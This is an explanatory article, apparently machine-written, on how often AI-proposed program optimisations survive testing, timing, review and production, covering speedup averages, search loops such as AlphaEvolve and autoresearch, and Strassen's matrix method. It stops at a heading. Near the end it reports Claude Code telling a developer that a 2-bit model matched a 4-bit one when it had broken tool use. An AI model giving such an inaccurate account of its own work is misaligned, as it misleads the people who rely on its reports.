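# AI-Generated Algorithmic Optimisations: What Works and How Often Proposals Survive Verification

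## What counts as an optimisation and when it has survived checking

Program optimisation means changing a program so that it does the same job with less time, memory or energy. For most of the history of computing, programmers and compilers (the programs that translate source code into machine instructions) did this work. Language models and automated search systems now also propose faster algorithms, rewrite code for graphics processors and send performance fixes to ordinary software projects. Their usefulness depends on how many of their proposals work, and that number varies greatly depending on what counts as a proposal and what counts as evidence that it works.

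An optimisation is a change that makes a program run faster or use fewer resources while keeping the behaviour its users rely on. A proposal is one change that an AI system puts forward, whether or not anyone has checked it, and the baseline is the existing program it would replace. Many AI systems work with an evaluator, a program that automatically scores each proposal, usually by testing whether its output is correct and then timing how long the code takes to run.

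### Four kinds of change

A program that finds repeated items in a list illustrates the main kinds of optimisation. The simplest version compares every item with every other. A better algorithm goes through the list only once, so the number of steps grows more slowly as the list gets longer. A better implementation uses the same method with less unnecessary work, for instance by reserving memory once at the start instead of repeatedly enlarging a table. A low-level rewrite fits the code to particular hardware, for instance by using a processor instruction that compares eight numbers at once. Such rewrites often target GPU kernels, which are small programs that each run one operation, such as a matrix multiplication, on a graphics processor. Most programs also contain numbers and rules of thumb that someone chose by hand, such as the list length below which the simple method is good enough,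 and tuning these is another kind of optimisation.

These changes differ in how widely their benefits apply. A better algorithm usually helps on any machine, but only above some input size, because it tends to add a fixed overhead that exceeds the time it saves on short lists. A rewrite for one chip may not help on another. A tuned threshold suits the inputs used to tune it but may not suit others.

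*How Do Coding Agents Optimize Software and Report Performance Validation?* (2026), a study of pull requests (proposed code changes that a project's maintainers merge or reject), divides optimisations more finely. It uses a catalogue of 59 patterns, whose broad categories include algorithms, memory and data locality, build infrastructure, and network and database access. Some of these categories span more than one of the four kinds above. For example, rearranging data so that the processor finds it nearby is partly better implementation and partly a matter of hardware.

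### Finding duplicates, fast and wrong

Suppose the list has 10,000 items. The plain version uses two nested loops to compare each item with every later one, which takes 10,000 × 9,999 / 2, or about 50 million, comparisons. The fast version keeps a hash set of the items it has already seen. A hash set computes a number from each item, called the hash, and uses it to decide where to store the item, so the program can look in one place instead of searching the whole set. This version does one lookup per item, or 10,000 in total. If the list doubles in length, the nested loops need about 200 million comparisons, while the hash set needs 20,000 lookups.

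That is 5,000 times fewer steps, but the gain in running time will be smaller because a lookup takes more work than a comparison. The Python documentation's *Time complexity of operations on built-in types* lists a set lookup as taking constant time on average, provided the hashes are well spread. If every item has the same hash, each lookup takes time proportional to the size of the set, and the advantage disappears.

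The fast version can also give different answers, most obviously by changing their order. The nested loops can report duplicates in list order, but if the new program collects them in a second set and returns that, the order is arbitrary, because sets do not record the order of insertion, as the Python documentation notes. Whether this is a bug depends on who uses the output. Hyrum's Law states that with enough users, somebody will depend on every observable behaviour of a system, whatever its documentation says. *Hash ordering and Hyrum's Law*, an engineer's account from 2021, describes how this affected a Java upgrade at Google. Java's documentation said that the order of items in a hash table might change, but it stayed the same for years at a time, and code across the company came to depend on it. The team eventually randomised the order to prevent this. *Fighting Hyrum's Law in LLVM*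 (2026) describes similar problems in compilers, including programs that depend on the order in which a sort happens to leave equal elements.

The two versions also differ on items that can't be hashed. *Sets* (Cafiero, 2025) explains that set elements must be hashable. Python lists are not, because their contents can change after the hash has fixed their place in the set. Given a list of lists, the nested loops work, but the hash set version stops with an error.

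The programmer Tim Peters dealt with this in a well-known recipe for the related job of removing duplicates. It tries hashing first, then sorting, which puts equal items side by side, and finally brute force. Each method is slower than the one before and assumes less about the data. The recipe wrongly assumes that if sorting raises no error, the items have a proper order. Some fifteen years after the first comments on the recipe's ActiveState page, a reader named Tom Tyndall posted the list [{a}, {b}, {a}] there as a counterexample. Python cannot hash these sets, but it can sort them without an error because "less than" between sets means "is a subset of". Neither {a} nor {b} is a subset of the other, so the sort leaves them where they are, the two copies of {a} do not end up side by side, and the recipe returns all three sets.

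An optimisation can change a program's output by changing how it tests for equality. The floating-point standard defines NaN ("not a number", the result of an undefined calculation) as unequal to everything, including itself. But Python's sets check whether two items are the same object in memory before checking whether they are equal, a rule the Python core developer ncoghlan (2011) described in a proposal to document it. So if one NaN object appears twice in a list, nested loops that test for equality find no duplicate, while a hash set finds one. It isn't clear which result is right.

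### What each check catches

A proposal can face up to six checks: it builds, it passes the tests, it runs measurably faster, somebody proves it equivalent to the baseline, a reviewer accepts it, and it stays in production. Many projects skip some of these, and the order varies.

Building a program catches misspelt names, missing libraries and, in some languages, mismatched types, but very few errors in behaviour. Python checks types only while a program runs, so the hash-set version starts and then fails at the first item it cannot hash.

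Tests run the program on chosen inputs and compare the results with known answers. Dijkstra argued in the 1969 working paper *Structured programming* that testing can reveal bugs but never establish that none are left, because the possible inputs vastly outnumber any sample. If a function has finitely many inputs, however, trying them all does prove it correct, as *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* explains. This is practical for a function of a single byte, which has 256 inputs, but not for a function of a 10,000-item list. A test suite that contains only lists of whole numbers and ignores order will pass the hash-set version despite all its faults.

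Tests can also be too strict. The Google account includes tests that required items in a particular order even though the program never guaranteed one. Such a test rejects a valid optimisation that changes the order. Someone therefore has to decide what counts as "the same result". *PerfCodeBench* (Jing, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks for comparing systems), requires exactly equal output for some tasks but allows small numerical differences for others, because adding decimal fractions in a different order can change the last digits.

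Timing identifies proposals that are correct but no faster, though the results depend on the inputs and the machine. A benchmark of ten-item lists could make the hash set look useless, and one with well-spread hashes will not show the slow worst case. If a program's running time varies by 3% from run to run, a measured 2% gain may be noise.

An equivalence proof is a machine-checked argument that two programs give the same result on every permitted input, whereas tests check only the inputs they run. The proof applies only to the inputs chosen as permitted and the results chosen for comparison. A proof about lists of whole numbers does not cover NaN, and a proof that treats the output as an unordered collection does not show that both programs return items in the same order. Ordinary equivalence proofs also do not show which program is faster.

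A reviewer can ask questions that automatic checks leave out, such as whether a small gain justifies forty extra lines of code, or whether another team depends on the old order. But reviewers miss subtle errors. They also reject correct changes for reasons of taste or time, so a rejection is weak evidence that a proposal was wrong.

Production tests a change on real data and real machines. A rollback, the removal of a change after it has caused a problem, is strong evidence against a proposal. The absence of a rollback is much weaker evidence in favour, because it may only mean that nobody has met the bad input yet or traced the damage back to the change. For example, the fault in Peters's recipe was on a public page for years.

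### Speedup and its averages

Speedup is the baseline's running time divided by the new program's. A speedup of 2x means the new program takes half the time, and a speedup below 1x means it is slower. Jing and colleagues use the median of repeated runs for both times, and count the speedup only if the new program compiles, runs and gives the right output.

People go wrong most easily when they average speedups over several programs. Amaral (2024), in *Effective Communication of Scientific Results*, calls the misuse of the arithmetic mean a pernicious error in the computing literature. If a change makes one program ten times faster and another ten times slower, the speedups are 10 and 0.1, and their arithmetic mean is 5.05, which suggests a large improvement. But if the new versions are taken as the baseline, the old versions have speedups of 0.1 and 10, and their mean is also 5.05. The textbook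 section *IMD4 Choosing the Right Mean* gives an example in which each of two computers appears 5.05 times faster than the other.

The usual remedy, which *How not to lie with statistics* recommended in 1986, is the geometric mean, which is the nth root of the product of the n speedups.

GM = (s₁ × s₂ × … × sₙ)^(1/n)

The geometric mean of 10 and 0.1 is 1, which means no change overall. *Guidelines for Experimental Algorithmics in Network Analysis* (2019) notes that the geometric mean of the ratios equals the ratio of the geometric means, so swapping the baseline only inverts the result.

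The geometric mean has its own bias, since it treats a given percentage gain as equally valuable however long the program runs. Nematallah (2026), in *One Mean Can't Rule Them All*, argues that the choice of mean should depend on what one wants to minimise. If one program takes 100 seconds and another takes one, making the short one ten times faster gives a geometric mean speedup of about 3.2x but cuts the total time by less than 1%. The sum of the running times is therefore a better measure when the goal is to reduce total time.

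Averaging speedups also requires a rule for failed proposals. One option is to count each as 1x, since the user keeps the old program. *Accelerate Bench* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that optimise whole applications, notes that under this rule the harmonic mean (the reciprocal of the average reciprocal) depends only on the average fraction of running time saved. The rule matters for the geometric mean too. If 20 proposals in 100 reach 2x and the rest fail, the geometric mean is 2x over the successes alone and about 1.15x over all 100 with failures counted as 1x.

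### One system, two success rates

The survival rate is the share of proposals that pass a stated check, so reporting it requires saying which proposals were counted as well as which check was used. In a hypothetical case, an AI system makes 100 proposals for a software project that does not require equivalence proofs.

| Check passed (invented figures) | Proposals left | Share of all 100 | Share of those that passed the previous check |
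|---|---|---|---|
| Builds | 80 | 80% | 80% |
| Passes the tests | 50 | 50% | 63% |
| Runs measurably faster | 20 | 20% | 40% |
| A reviewer accepts it | 6 | 6% | 30% |
| Still in production after six months | 5 | 5% | 83% |

A reviewer then carefully checks the 20 proposals that passed the automatic checks. Eighteen are good, one gives wrong answers on inputs that no test covered, and one appears faster only because of measurement noise.

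A sceptic can report a success rate of 5%, the share of all proposals still in production, while the system's developers can report 90%, because 18 of the 20 proposals that passed the evaluator were good. Both figures are accurate. They differ partly because the project turned down many good changes, but mostly because they have different denominators. The 18 good proposals are 90% of the 20 that passed the evaluator but 18% of all 100. Success can also mean improving a program at least once. If the system made ten attempts at each of ten programs, and nine programs got at least one good change, the success rate by that measure is also 90%.

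Published work also mixes denominators. *PerfCodeBench* reports how often a model beats the baseline as a share of all tasks, but how often it closes at least 80% of the gap to an expert's version as a share of "comparable" tasks only. For how often a model matches the expert, the formula divides by all tasks, but the results caption refers to comparable ones.

The two bad proposals among the 20 are false acceptances, which are wrong or useless proposals that a check let through. They make up 10% of what the evaluator accepted, but if the other 80 proposals all deserved to fail, they are only 2 of 82 bad proposals, or 2.4%.

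The question of whether AI is good at optimisation can mean three things. The first is whether AI can ever produce a useful optimisation, and one well-checked example is enough to show that it can, however many attempts failed before it. The second is how often a single attempt is good, which is 18% in the invented case. The third is how often an accepted proposal is good, which is 90% in that case after the automatic checks. This last figure is the one that matters to someone about to install a proposal, and it depends on the system as much as on the evaluator. If a weaker system made only 2 good proposals in every 100, the same evaluator would accept about as many bad proposals as good ones, and slightly under half of those it accepted would be good.

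Accepted changes also accumulate in the same program. Dijkstra pointed out that if each of a program's N components is correct with probability p, the whole program works with probability at most p^N. If twenty accepted optimisations are each 90% likely to be good and fail independently, the chance that all of them are good is about 12%.

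## How automated search works and how many attempts each improvement takes

Most systems that optimise programs automatically repeat three steps. A model edits the code, an evaluator scores the result, and the system keeps the better versions and builds on them. One well-documented run from 2026 took about 2 attempts per kept change, and another took about 35. A longer search has more chances to keep a change that only looked better because of a lucky measurement.

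### Keep or revert

The simplest search works on one program at a time.

```
best = the existing program
best_score = evaluate(best)
history = []

while there is budget left:
    candidate = model.edit(best, history)
    score = evaluate(candidate)        # tests first, then speed
    if candidate passes the tests and score > best_score:
        best, best_score = candidate, score      # keep
    # otherwise the next edit starts from best again (revert)
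    history.append((candidate, score))

return best
```

In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher and founding employee of OpenAI, released autoresearch, a small system that runs this loop on the code for training a language model. Tan's *Karpathy Just Turned One GPU Into a Research Lab* describes its three files. The first prepares the data and never changes. The second holds the model and the training procedure, about 630 lines, and the agent may edit any of it. The third contains a person's instructions to the agent in plain language. Each experiment trains a small model for exactly five minutes and then measures how well it predicts text it has not seen. The agent commits the change if the score improves and discards it otherwise. It can run about 12 experiments an hour.

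The five-minute time limit makes the score reflect both speed and quality, because a faster program processes more text in that time. It also makes the score depend on the machine, so people with different hardware cannot compare their scores, according to the autoresearch documentation.

A keep-or-revert loop can miss improvements that need more than one edit. For instance, rearranging a program's data may slow the program down until a second edit changes the code that reads the data. The loop reverts the first edit because of the slowdown, so it never tests the two together.

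### A population of programs

AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, avoids this by keeping many programs at once. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes a loop roughly like this.

```
database = [(existing program, its scores)]

repeat, on many machines at once:
    parent, examples = pick programs from database
    prompt = instructions + examples + parent + their scores
    model = the fast one or, occasionally, the strong one
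    candidate = parent with the model's edits applied
    if candidate does well on small, cheap tests:
        scores = run the larger tests
        add (candidate, scores) to database

return the best program in database
```

The user supplies the evaluator and marks the parts of the code that the system may change. The prompt contains several earlier programs with their scores, and can include background such as equations or research papers. The model outputs pairs of old and new code, and the system replaces the old code in the parent program with the new. In the version Novikov and colleagues tested, Gemini 2.0 Flash produced many ideas quickly, and the slower Gemini 2.0 Pro occasionally produced better ones.

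The database combines two older techniques, MAP-Elites and islands. *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (2026) explains how they work in OpenEvolve, an open-source system that resembles AlphaEvolve. MAP-Elites sorts programs into cells by their features, which in OpenEvolve are the length of the code and how much it differs from other programs. Each cell keeps only its best program, so a long, unusual program can survive even if a short, ordinary one is faster. Islands are separate populations that occasionally exchange a few programs, which stops one early success from taking over the search.

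Staged evaluation saves time mostly by rejecting bad proposals before the full test. Suppose a small test takes one minute and the full test takes an hour. Running the full test on 100 proposals takes 100 hours, but if all 100 take the small test first and only 20 pass, the total is under 22 hours. However, the small test can also reject a good proposal. A small test that used ten-item lists might reject the hash-set version of the duplicate finder, whose advantage appears only on longer lists.

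Novikov and colleagues also compare AlphaEvolve with FunSearch, their group's earlier system. FunSearch evolved single functions of up to 20 lines and used millions of model outputs, while AlphaEvolve evolves files of up to hundreds of lines and needs only thousands.

To find out which parts of AlphaEvolve matter, they ran ablations, meaning experiments that remove one component at a time. One task was to find ways of multiplying matrices with fewer multiplications, and the other was to find how many equal spheres can touch a central one. On the matrix task they tried five reduced versions:

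- no evolution, so the model always starts from the initial program
- no problem-specific background in the prompt
- no prompts that the model itself has improved
- permission to change only one function instead of the whole file
- a single small model instead of the mix

Each reduced version did worse than the full system. Only the first two were tested on the sphere task, and both did worse there too. The evidence is fairly thin, since it comes from two mathematical tasks with three runs per setting, and neither task involved making existing software faster. *TurboEvolve* (2026) notes that results in this kind of search vary so much between runs that confirming an apparent improvement is expensive.

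*Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (2026) found less benefit from elaborate systems. It compared two simple search methods with popular evolutionary ones in several domains, including mathematical bounds. For those bounds, simple and complex methods did about equally well when they searched the same space of programs, and enlarging the space helped all of them. This only partly conflicts with AlphaEvolve's findings, because its single-function ablation also shrinks the space of programs, so the poor result fits both accounts. AlphaEvolve's results without evolution are harder to reconcile. Anyone applying such a system to ordinary software should probably try the simple loop first.

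### Autoresearch and its 700 experiments

Karpathy let his agent work for two days on the training code of a small language model. According to *'The Karpathy Loop'* (Kahn, 2026), the agent ran 700 experiments and found 20 changes that helped, about 3% of its attempts.

The changes the agent found on a model of depth 12 also worked on a larger model of depth 24, according to Karpathy's own notes, nanochat's *Leaderboard*. Nanochat is his project for training small language models cheaply, and the leaderboard measures how long eight GPUs take to train a model that outperforms GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, on a set of 22 tests. The changes cut that time by 11%, from 2.02 to 1.80 hours.

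The notes also show how noisy the test score is. Before the agent's changes, Karpathy trained the same model seven times. The runs averaged 0.2571, just above GPT-2's score of 0.2565, but three of them fell below it. With the changes, five runs averaged 0.2690 despite the shorter training. The difference is more than twice the standard deviation of the seven earlier scores, so it is unlikely to be luck. This is good evidence that the changes work as a package, but much weaker evidence that each of them helps.

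Other counts from autoresearch show higher rates. Tan reports that a run on the full nanochat code with eight GPUs kept 29 changes from 276 experiments (11%), and a run of the small public version kept 15 from 83 (18%). The 15 may include the unmodified starting program, because it is the first kept point listed on the chart. The 276-experiment run could be an early stage of the 700-experiment run, since Karpathy said he would leave it going. If so, the two reports must define success differently, because a running total of kept changes cannot fall from 29 to 20.

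In *Auto-research*, adlrocha reports that some gains from one session failed to replicate in the next, and quotes Karpathy as saying, "These things are fragile." Among the 15 kept changes, one that failed to replicate was a 5% warm-up, a short phase of gentler training at the start.

Critics told Karpathy that he had rediscovered AutoML, the automatic tuning of machine-learning models that large laboratories have used for years. According to Kahn, he replied that his agent writes arbitrary code and learns from earlier experiments. Most of the kept changes alter a number or a setting, such as the batch size or a learning rate, which partly supports the critics, but the loop does not restrict the agent to such changes.

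### Engineering a minimum-cut program

An agent made much larger changes to VieCut, a C++ package that computes minimum cuts. A minimum cut divides a graph's nodes into two groups so that the edges between the groups have the smallest possible total weight. VieCut's developers had already tuned it extensively by hand. In *Agentic Algorithm Engineering*, Bader, Chhabra and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 5 the program, a benchmark of 53 graphs and a six-step cycle.

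1. Model: work out where the program spends its time.
2. Design: state a hypothesis that a particular change will improve a particular quantity, by roughly how much and why.
3. Analysis: predict the effect, and drop ideas that are not worth running.
4. Implementation: make the smallest change that tests the hypothesis.
5. Experiment: run the benchmark.
6. Evaluation: keep the change, revert it or repair a crash.

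The agent could not alter the benchmark or its timing method. It accepted a change only if the geometric mean of the running times improved, every graph ran to completion and every answer matched the original program's. It also discarded small gains that added a lot of complexity. In a session with one thread, the agent ran 16 experiments and kept 11 changes. In a second session, which started from the improved code and used 32 threads, it ran 28 and kept 12. In total it kept 23 of 44, or 52%. A person then read all 23 changes to check for correctness.

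The largest gain with one thread came from changing the priority queue, the structure that determines which node the algorithm visits next. The original code reserved space for every possible priority, and the number of priorities grew with the value of the cut. On one graph with 8,000 nodes, the queue needed about 200 GiB of memory, and the program rebuilt it in every round. For graphs with very large cuts, the agent switched to a binary heap, whose size depends on the number of nodes. The time for that graph fell from 215 seconds to 3.5, and the whole benchmark ran 1.54x faster. Two other changes stopped the program from storing every intermediate graph, for gains of 1.28x and 1.22x, and a fourth change gave 1.09x by skipping the main computation when the preliminary phase had already found the exact answer. Together, these four changes give a speedup of about 2.6x. Most of the others added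 1% to 5% each.

With 32 threads, the agent's largest gain, 1.47x, came from removing a preliminary phase that ran on one thread on small graphs while the others sat idle. Another 1.29x came from dividing the work so that threads no longer wrote to the same data. Bader and colleagues acknowledge that none of these changes was a new algorithm.

The 23 changes cost about $350 in API fees, or $15 each, though this leaves out machine time and the human review.

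The headline speedup depends heavily on the choice of graphs. With one thread, the geometric mean fell from 25.0 to 7.28 seconds, a speedup of 3.44x. But 33 of the 53 graphs came from generators that produce difficult cases for this kind of algorithm, and those ran 6.26x faster. The other 20 came from real web and social networks, the kind of graph the developers had tuned for, and they ran only 1.28x faster. The overall figure follows from the two groups:

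(1.28²⁰ × 6.26³³)^(1/53) ≈ 3.44

If the benchmark had contained 33 real graphs and 20 generated ones, and each group's average gain had stayed the same, the same code would have scored about 2.3x. Bader and colleagues also enlarged the generated graphs until they took seconds to minutes to process and kept the three slowest of each family, which left more room for improvement.

The gap between the speedups on generated and real graphs is wider with 32 threads. The new version was 21.49x faster on the 49 generated graphs that the original program could solve, but only 1.63x faster on the real graphs. The original program could not solve another 4 generated graphs.

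### Why 3% and 52% are not comparable

| Run | Attempts | Kept | Share kept | What the evaluator measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoresearch, two days (Kahn) | 700 | 20 | 3% | Training of a small language model |
| Autoresearch, full nanochat code (Tan) | 276 | 29 | 11% | Training of a small language model |
| Autoresearch, public version (Tan) | 83 | 15 | 18% | Prediction error after five minutes of training |
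| VieCut, 1 thread (Bader and colleagues) | 16 | 11 | 69% | Time on 53 graphs, with the same answers |
| VieCut, 32 threads (Bader and colleagues) | 28 | 12 | 43% | Time on 53 graphs, with the same answers |

These figures count different attempts, which is one reason they do not show that the VieCut agent was 17 times better than Karpathy's. The VieCut agent had to predict the effect of each idea and could drop weak ones before running them, so those ideas are not among the 44 counted. An autoresearch agent can try an idea and lose only five minutes if it fails. Trying every idea lowers the share that succeed, but it may produce more successes in a day.

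The starting points also differed. Karpathy and others had already tuned nanochat for the task on which he measured the agent's changes. VieCut's developers had tuned it for real networks, but most of the benchmark graphs broke their assumptions. An oversized 200 GiB queue is much easier to find than a better learning rate in a well-tuned program.

Kept changes also differ in how much they help, which a count of them doesn't measure. VieCut's 23 changes made the benchmark many times faster, while the 20 from autoresearch cut training time by 11%.

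Some reports give numbers that can be mistaken for a success rate. Shopify's chief executive, Tobias Lütke, used a variant of autoresearch on Liquid, the company's template software. Willison (2026) reports 93 commits from around 120 experiments, and a 53% improvement on benchmarks. The ratio of commits to experiments, about 78%, is not a success rate, because one experiment can take several commits and a commit can record something else, such as a correction.

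### A search that published its failures

In spring 2026, the AI company Prime Intellect ran a much larger search, described in *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026). Two agents, Claude Code and Codex, tried to train a small language model to a fixed quality in as few steps as possible, changing only the training method and its settings. They worked for about two weeks and used some 14,000 GPU-hours. Claude Code reached that quality in 2,930 steps, 2% fewer than the human record of 2,990. Prime Intellect released about 10,000 run logs along with the agents' notes.

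Many of the 10,000 runs tested different settings of one idea, and others repeated a run with new random numbers to see whether a gain was real. Both agents also set several records along the way, so this was not one success in 10,000 attempts. The agents built heavily on methods that people were publishing at the same time, and Prime Intellect's staff intervened about 100 times, mostly to check on progress.

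In one phase, the agents could test an idea only if it passed a novelty check. None of the ideas they tried under this rule improved the baseline. Prime Intellect concluded that the agents were good at tuning and combining known methods but struggled to come up with new ones.

Judging from the logs, the agents also seem to have discarded good ideas. They sometimes tested a new method without first adjusting the learning rate to suit it, and Codex stopped some runs too early. Some attempts may therefore have failed only because the agent chose poor settings. *MadEvolve* (Li, Zang and Münchmeyer, 2026), which searches for cosmology algorithms, addresses this by automatically tuning the numbers in each new program before scoring it. The tuning makes each attempt take more compute, and it changes the hit rate even though the quality of the model's ideas stays the same.

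### The chance of at least one hit

If every attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that n attempts all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of at least one hit is therefore

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With a hit rate of 3%, a search needs 23 attempts for a 50% chance of at least one hit and 99 for a 95% chance. With a hit rate of 52%, four attempts give about a 95% chance. Even a hit rate of 0.1% gives a 95% chance after about 3,000 attempts.

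Real attempts are not independent, because models repeat themselves. *Mutation Without Variation* (2026) tested this with 150 chains of 300 edits each, using 50 prompts. In 71% of the chains, the model produced fewer than 100 different programs. The median chain contained about 10 different program structures, compared with 143 for a classical method that replaces pieces of a program at random. If 300 attempts produce 100 different programs, and each has a 1% chance of being good, the chance of finding at least one good program is 63%, compared with the 95% that the formula gives for 300 independent attempts. Showing the model its earlier attempts, as both loops above do, may reduce the repetition.

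The hit rate can also fall as the easy improvements run out. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, measured this for language models that rewrite their own instructions, using 600 test questions kept out of the search. On one task, at least 75% of the first rewrites of a one-sentence instruction were improvements. Across their tasks and models, 4% to 39% of later rewrites improved on the version they replaced. VieCut's rate also fell, from 69% to 43%, but its second session dealt with parallel code, so it is hard to tell whether the drop came from that change or from easy improvements running out.

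### Lucky measurements

The formula assumes that the evaluator identifies hits correctly, but a noisy evaluator also produces false positives. Suppose that 100 changes have no effect on speed, and that random variation gives each measured gain a standard deviation of 1%. The measured gains average zero, but the search picks the largest. The expected maximum of 100 draws from a normal distribution is about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner looks about 2.5% faster. The apparent gain is about 1.0% with 4 changes and about 3.1% with 700.

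Usually some of the differences are real. Hu and Tang give a formula for this case, which in simplified form is

expected overstatement = (1 − h²) × σ × κ

Here σ is the standard deviation of the measured gains, κ is the expected maximum from the previous paragraph (2.5 for 100 changes), and h² is the share of the variance in measured gains that comes from real differences. If the real gains and the noise each have a standard deviation of 1%, then σ is about 1.4% and h² is one half. The best of 100 changes then looks about 3.5% better than the average change, and half of that difference comes from noise.

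A keep-or-revert loop can accept several worthless changes in a row. If it measures the current program again before each comparison, a worthless change has an even chance of scoring better, so the loop keeps about 50 of every 100. If it compares each change with the best score so far, every lucky result makes the next one less likely. The loop then keeps about 4 of the first 100 worthless changes and about 6 of the first 700. Autoresearch kept 20 of 700 changes, well above what luck alone would produce, and the results on the larger model are further evidence of a real gain, but a few of the 20 could still be luck.

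Hu and Tang measured the size of this effect in practice. When their loops chose between instructions using the same 16 questions each time, the final score was 13 to 20 percentage points higher on those questions than on questions outside the search. With 256 questions, the gap was 1 to 5 points. They also tested two published tools for improving prompts. With 16 questions, the measured gains were too high by up to 26 points for GEPA and 7 points for MIPROv2. These figures are for accuracy, not running time, so their sizes do not carry over to program optimisation, but both kinds of search choose the best of several noisy scores.

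### Re-measuring and held-out instances

Measuring the winner again removes the bias from lucky timing if the new measurements replace the old one. The winner of 100 worthless changes looked 2.5% faster, but new measurements of it will average zero speedup.

A larger example shows how much this helps. Suppose that 30 of 1,000 changes each make a program 2% faster, the other 970 do nothing, and the noise is again 1%. If the search accepts every change that measures at least 2% faster, it keeps about 15 of the good changes and 22 of the useless ones, so most accepted changes are useless. If it then takes nine fresh measurements of each of the 37 and averages them, the noise falls to a third of a percent. A threshold of 1% now removes nearly all of the 22 useless changes while keeping nearly all of the 15 good ones. This takes 333 extra measurements, a third of the original number, and doesn't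 recover the 15 good changes that missed the first threshold.

VieCut's agent timed each graph only once per experiment, but it averaged over 53 graphs. If the timings vary independently, this makes the average about seven times less noisy than a single timing. Bader and colleagues use this argument to justify accepting a gain of only 2.7%. The argument is weaker if something slows the whole machine during one experiment, because averaging does not remove an error that affects every timing in the same direction.

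Repeating the measurements cannot correct for tuning on the instances used for scoring. The VieCut agent chose its thresholds, such as treating graphs with fewer than 10,000 nodes differently, on the same 53 graphs that produced the reported speedups. Timing those graphs a hundred times would confirm the speedups but would not show whether the thresholds suit other graphs. Testing that requires instances the search has never used. When AlphaEvolve tuned a matrix-multiplication kernel, Novikov and colleagues used half of the input sizes for the search and the other half for the final test. Bader and colleagues leave such a test for later. They argue that the largest gains came from removing work that grows with the size of the graph or the cut, which is a good reason to expect those gains on similar graphs. The argument is less convincing for the exact thresholds and for the changes that gained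 a few percent.

Instances that have influenced a choice no longer count as held out. Hu and Tang found that scoring the first and last versions on 64 fresh questions removed the average bias, although individual estimates were still off by about 6 points. But better estimates did not improve the search, since none of the stricter acceptance rules they tested reliably beat keeping whichever version scored higher.

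A search can also keep changes that later prove harmful in combination with others. Prime Intellect had the agents remove the components of their final programs one at a time and measure the effect. In Claude Code's last version, this pruning and some retuning saved about 20 steps, a third of its final lead over the human record.

Fresh measurements and new instances do not catch a fault that the evaluator does not look for. The developer Dan Woods had Claude Code run 90 experiments to fit a very large language model onto a laptop. The resulting version stored most of the model's numbers in 2 bits each, and Claude reported that its output was indistinguishable from that of a 4-bit version. Willison reports that Woods later found the 2-bit version had broken the model's ability to use tools and switched to 4 bits, which cut the speed from over 5.5 tokens (pieces of words) per second to 4.36.

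## Algorithms that were new when AI found them

For some mathematical problems, an evaluator can avoid the kind of gap that misled Woods. A method for multiplying two 4×4 matrices, for example, is a short list of formulas, and a computer can quickly confirm that they are correct for every input. AI systems have been finding better methods of this kind since 2022. In autumn 2026, OpenAI's models also settled how fast matrix multiplication can get in theory, but few of these results make real programs faster.

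### New, correct and useful

An algorithm is new if no earlier published method does as well under the same conditions. A new algorithm may not be useful, for instance if it only outperforms earlier methods on inputs too large for any computer to store. The changes to VieCut were useful but not new.

No evaluator can check novelty the way it checks correctness, because that would require comparing the result with everything ever published. A claim of novelty can be overturned whenever somebody finds an older paper with the same result. *What the Machine Invented* (Xie, 2026) examines 38 groups of results from a large release of AI-written mathematics and lists "rediscovery without citation" among the recurring patterns.

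### Seven multiplications instead of eight

A matrix is a rectangular table of numbers. Each entry in the product of two matrices combines a row of the first with a column of the second. For 2×2 matrices, the top-left entry is a11·b11 + a12·b21, which takes two multiplications. The other three entries have the same form, so the whole product takes 8 (Pietraho, 2022, *Fast matrix multiplication*). In 1969 the German mathematician Volker Strassen found a way to do it with 7.

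```
m1 = (a11 + a22)(b11 + b22)
m2 = (a21 + a22) b11
m3 = a11 (b12 - b22)
m4 = a22 (b21 - b11)
m5 = (a11 + a12) b22
m6 = (a21 - a11)(b11 + b12)
m7 = (a12 - a22)(b21 + b22)

c11 = m1 + m4 - m5 + m7        c12 = m3 + m5
c21 = m2 + m4                  c22 = m1 - m2 + m3 + m6
```

The entry c12 is the easiest to check by hand. Expanding m3 + m5 gives a11·b12 − a11·b22 + a11·b22 + a12·b22. The two middle terms cancel, leaving a11·b12 + a12·b22, which is the correct entry.

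Strassen's method needs 18 additions and subtractions where the ordinary one needs 4, so it is a poor way to multiply matrices of single numbers. It saves time when the entries are themselves large matrices, because multiplying large matrices takes far longer than adding them. The order of multiplication then matters, since AB and BA usually differ for matrices, but the formulas still work because they always keep the factor from the first matrix on the left.

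A 4×4 matrix is a 2×2 arrangement of 2×2 blocks. Strassen's formulas multiply two such arrangements with 7 block multiplications, each of which takes 7 ordinary ones, so the total is 49 instead of 64. Repeating the step k times multiplies n×n matrices, where n = 2ᵏ, in 7ᵏ ≈ n^2.807 multiplications. Chan (2020) takes this result as the starting point for later methods with smaller exponents in *Notes on Fast Matrix Multiplication*.

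### Checking a candidate exactly

Any method of this type is a table of coefficients. Each product r multiplies a weighted sum of the first matrix's entries, with weights u, by a weighted sum of the second's, with weights v. Each entry of the answer is a sum of the products with weights w. Expanding the formulas shows how often each term a_ij·b_kl appears in each entry c_pq, and the method is correct exactly when

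Σᵣ uᵣ(i,j) × vᵣ(k,l) × wᵣ(p,q) = 1 if i = p, j = k and l = q, and 0 otherwise

This makes 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 equations for 2×2 matrices and 16 × 16 × 16 = 4,096 for 4×4 matrices. If they all hold, the method works for every pair of matrices, so nobody has to choose test inputs.

The coefficients have to be exact. A numerical search may end with a value such as 0.4999998, and someone must replace it with 1/2 and check all the equations again. The check assumes exact arithmetic, so it does not cover rounding errors on a real processor.

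### AlphaTensor, AlphaDev and FunSearch

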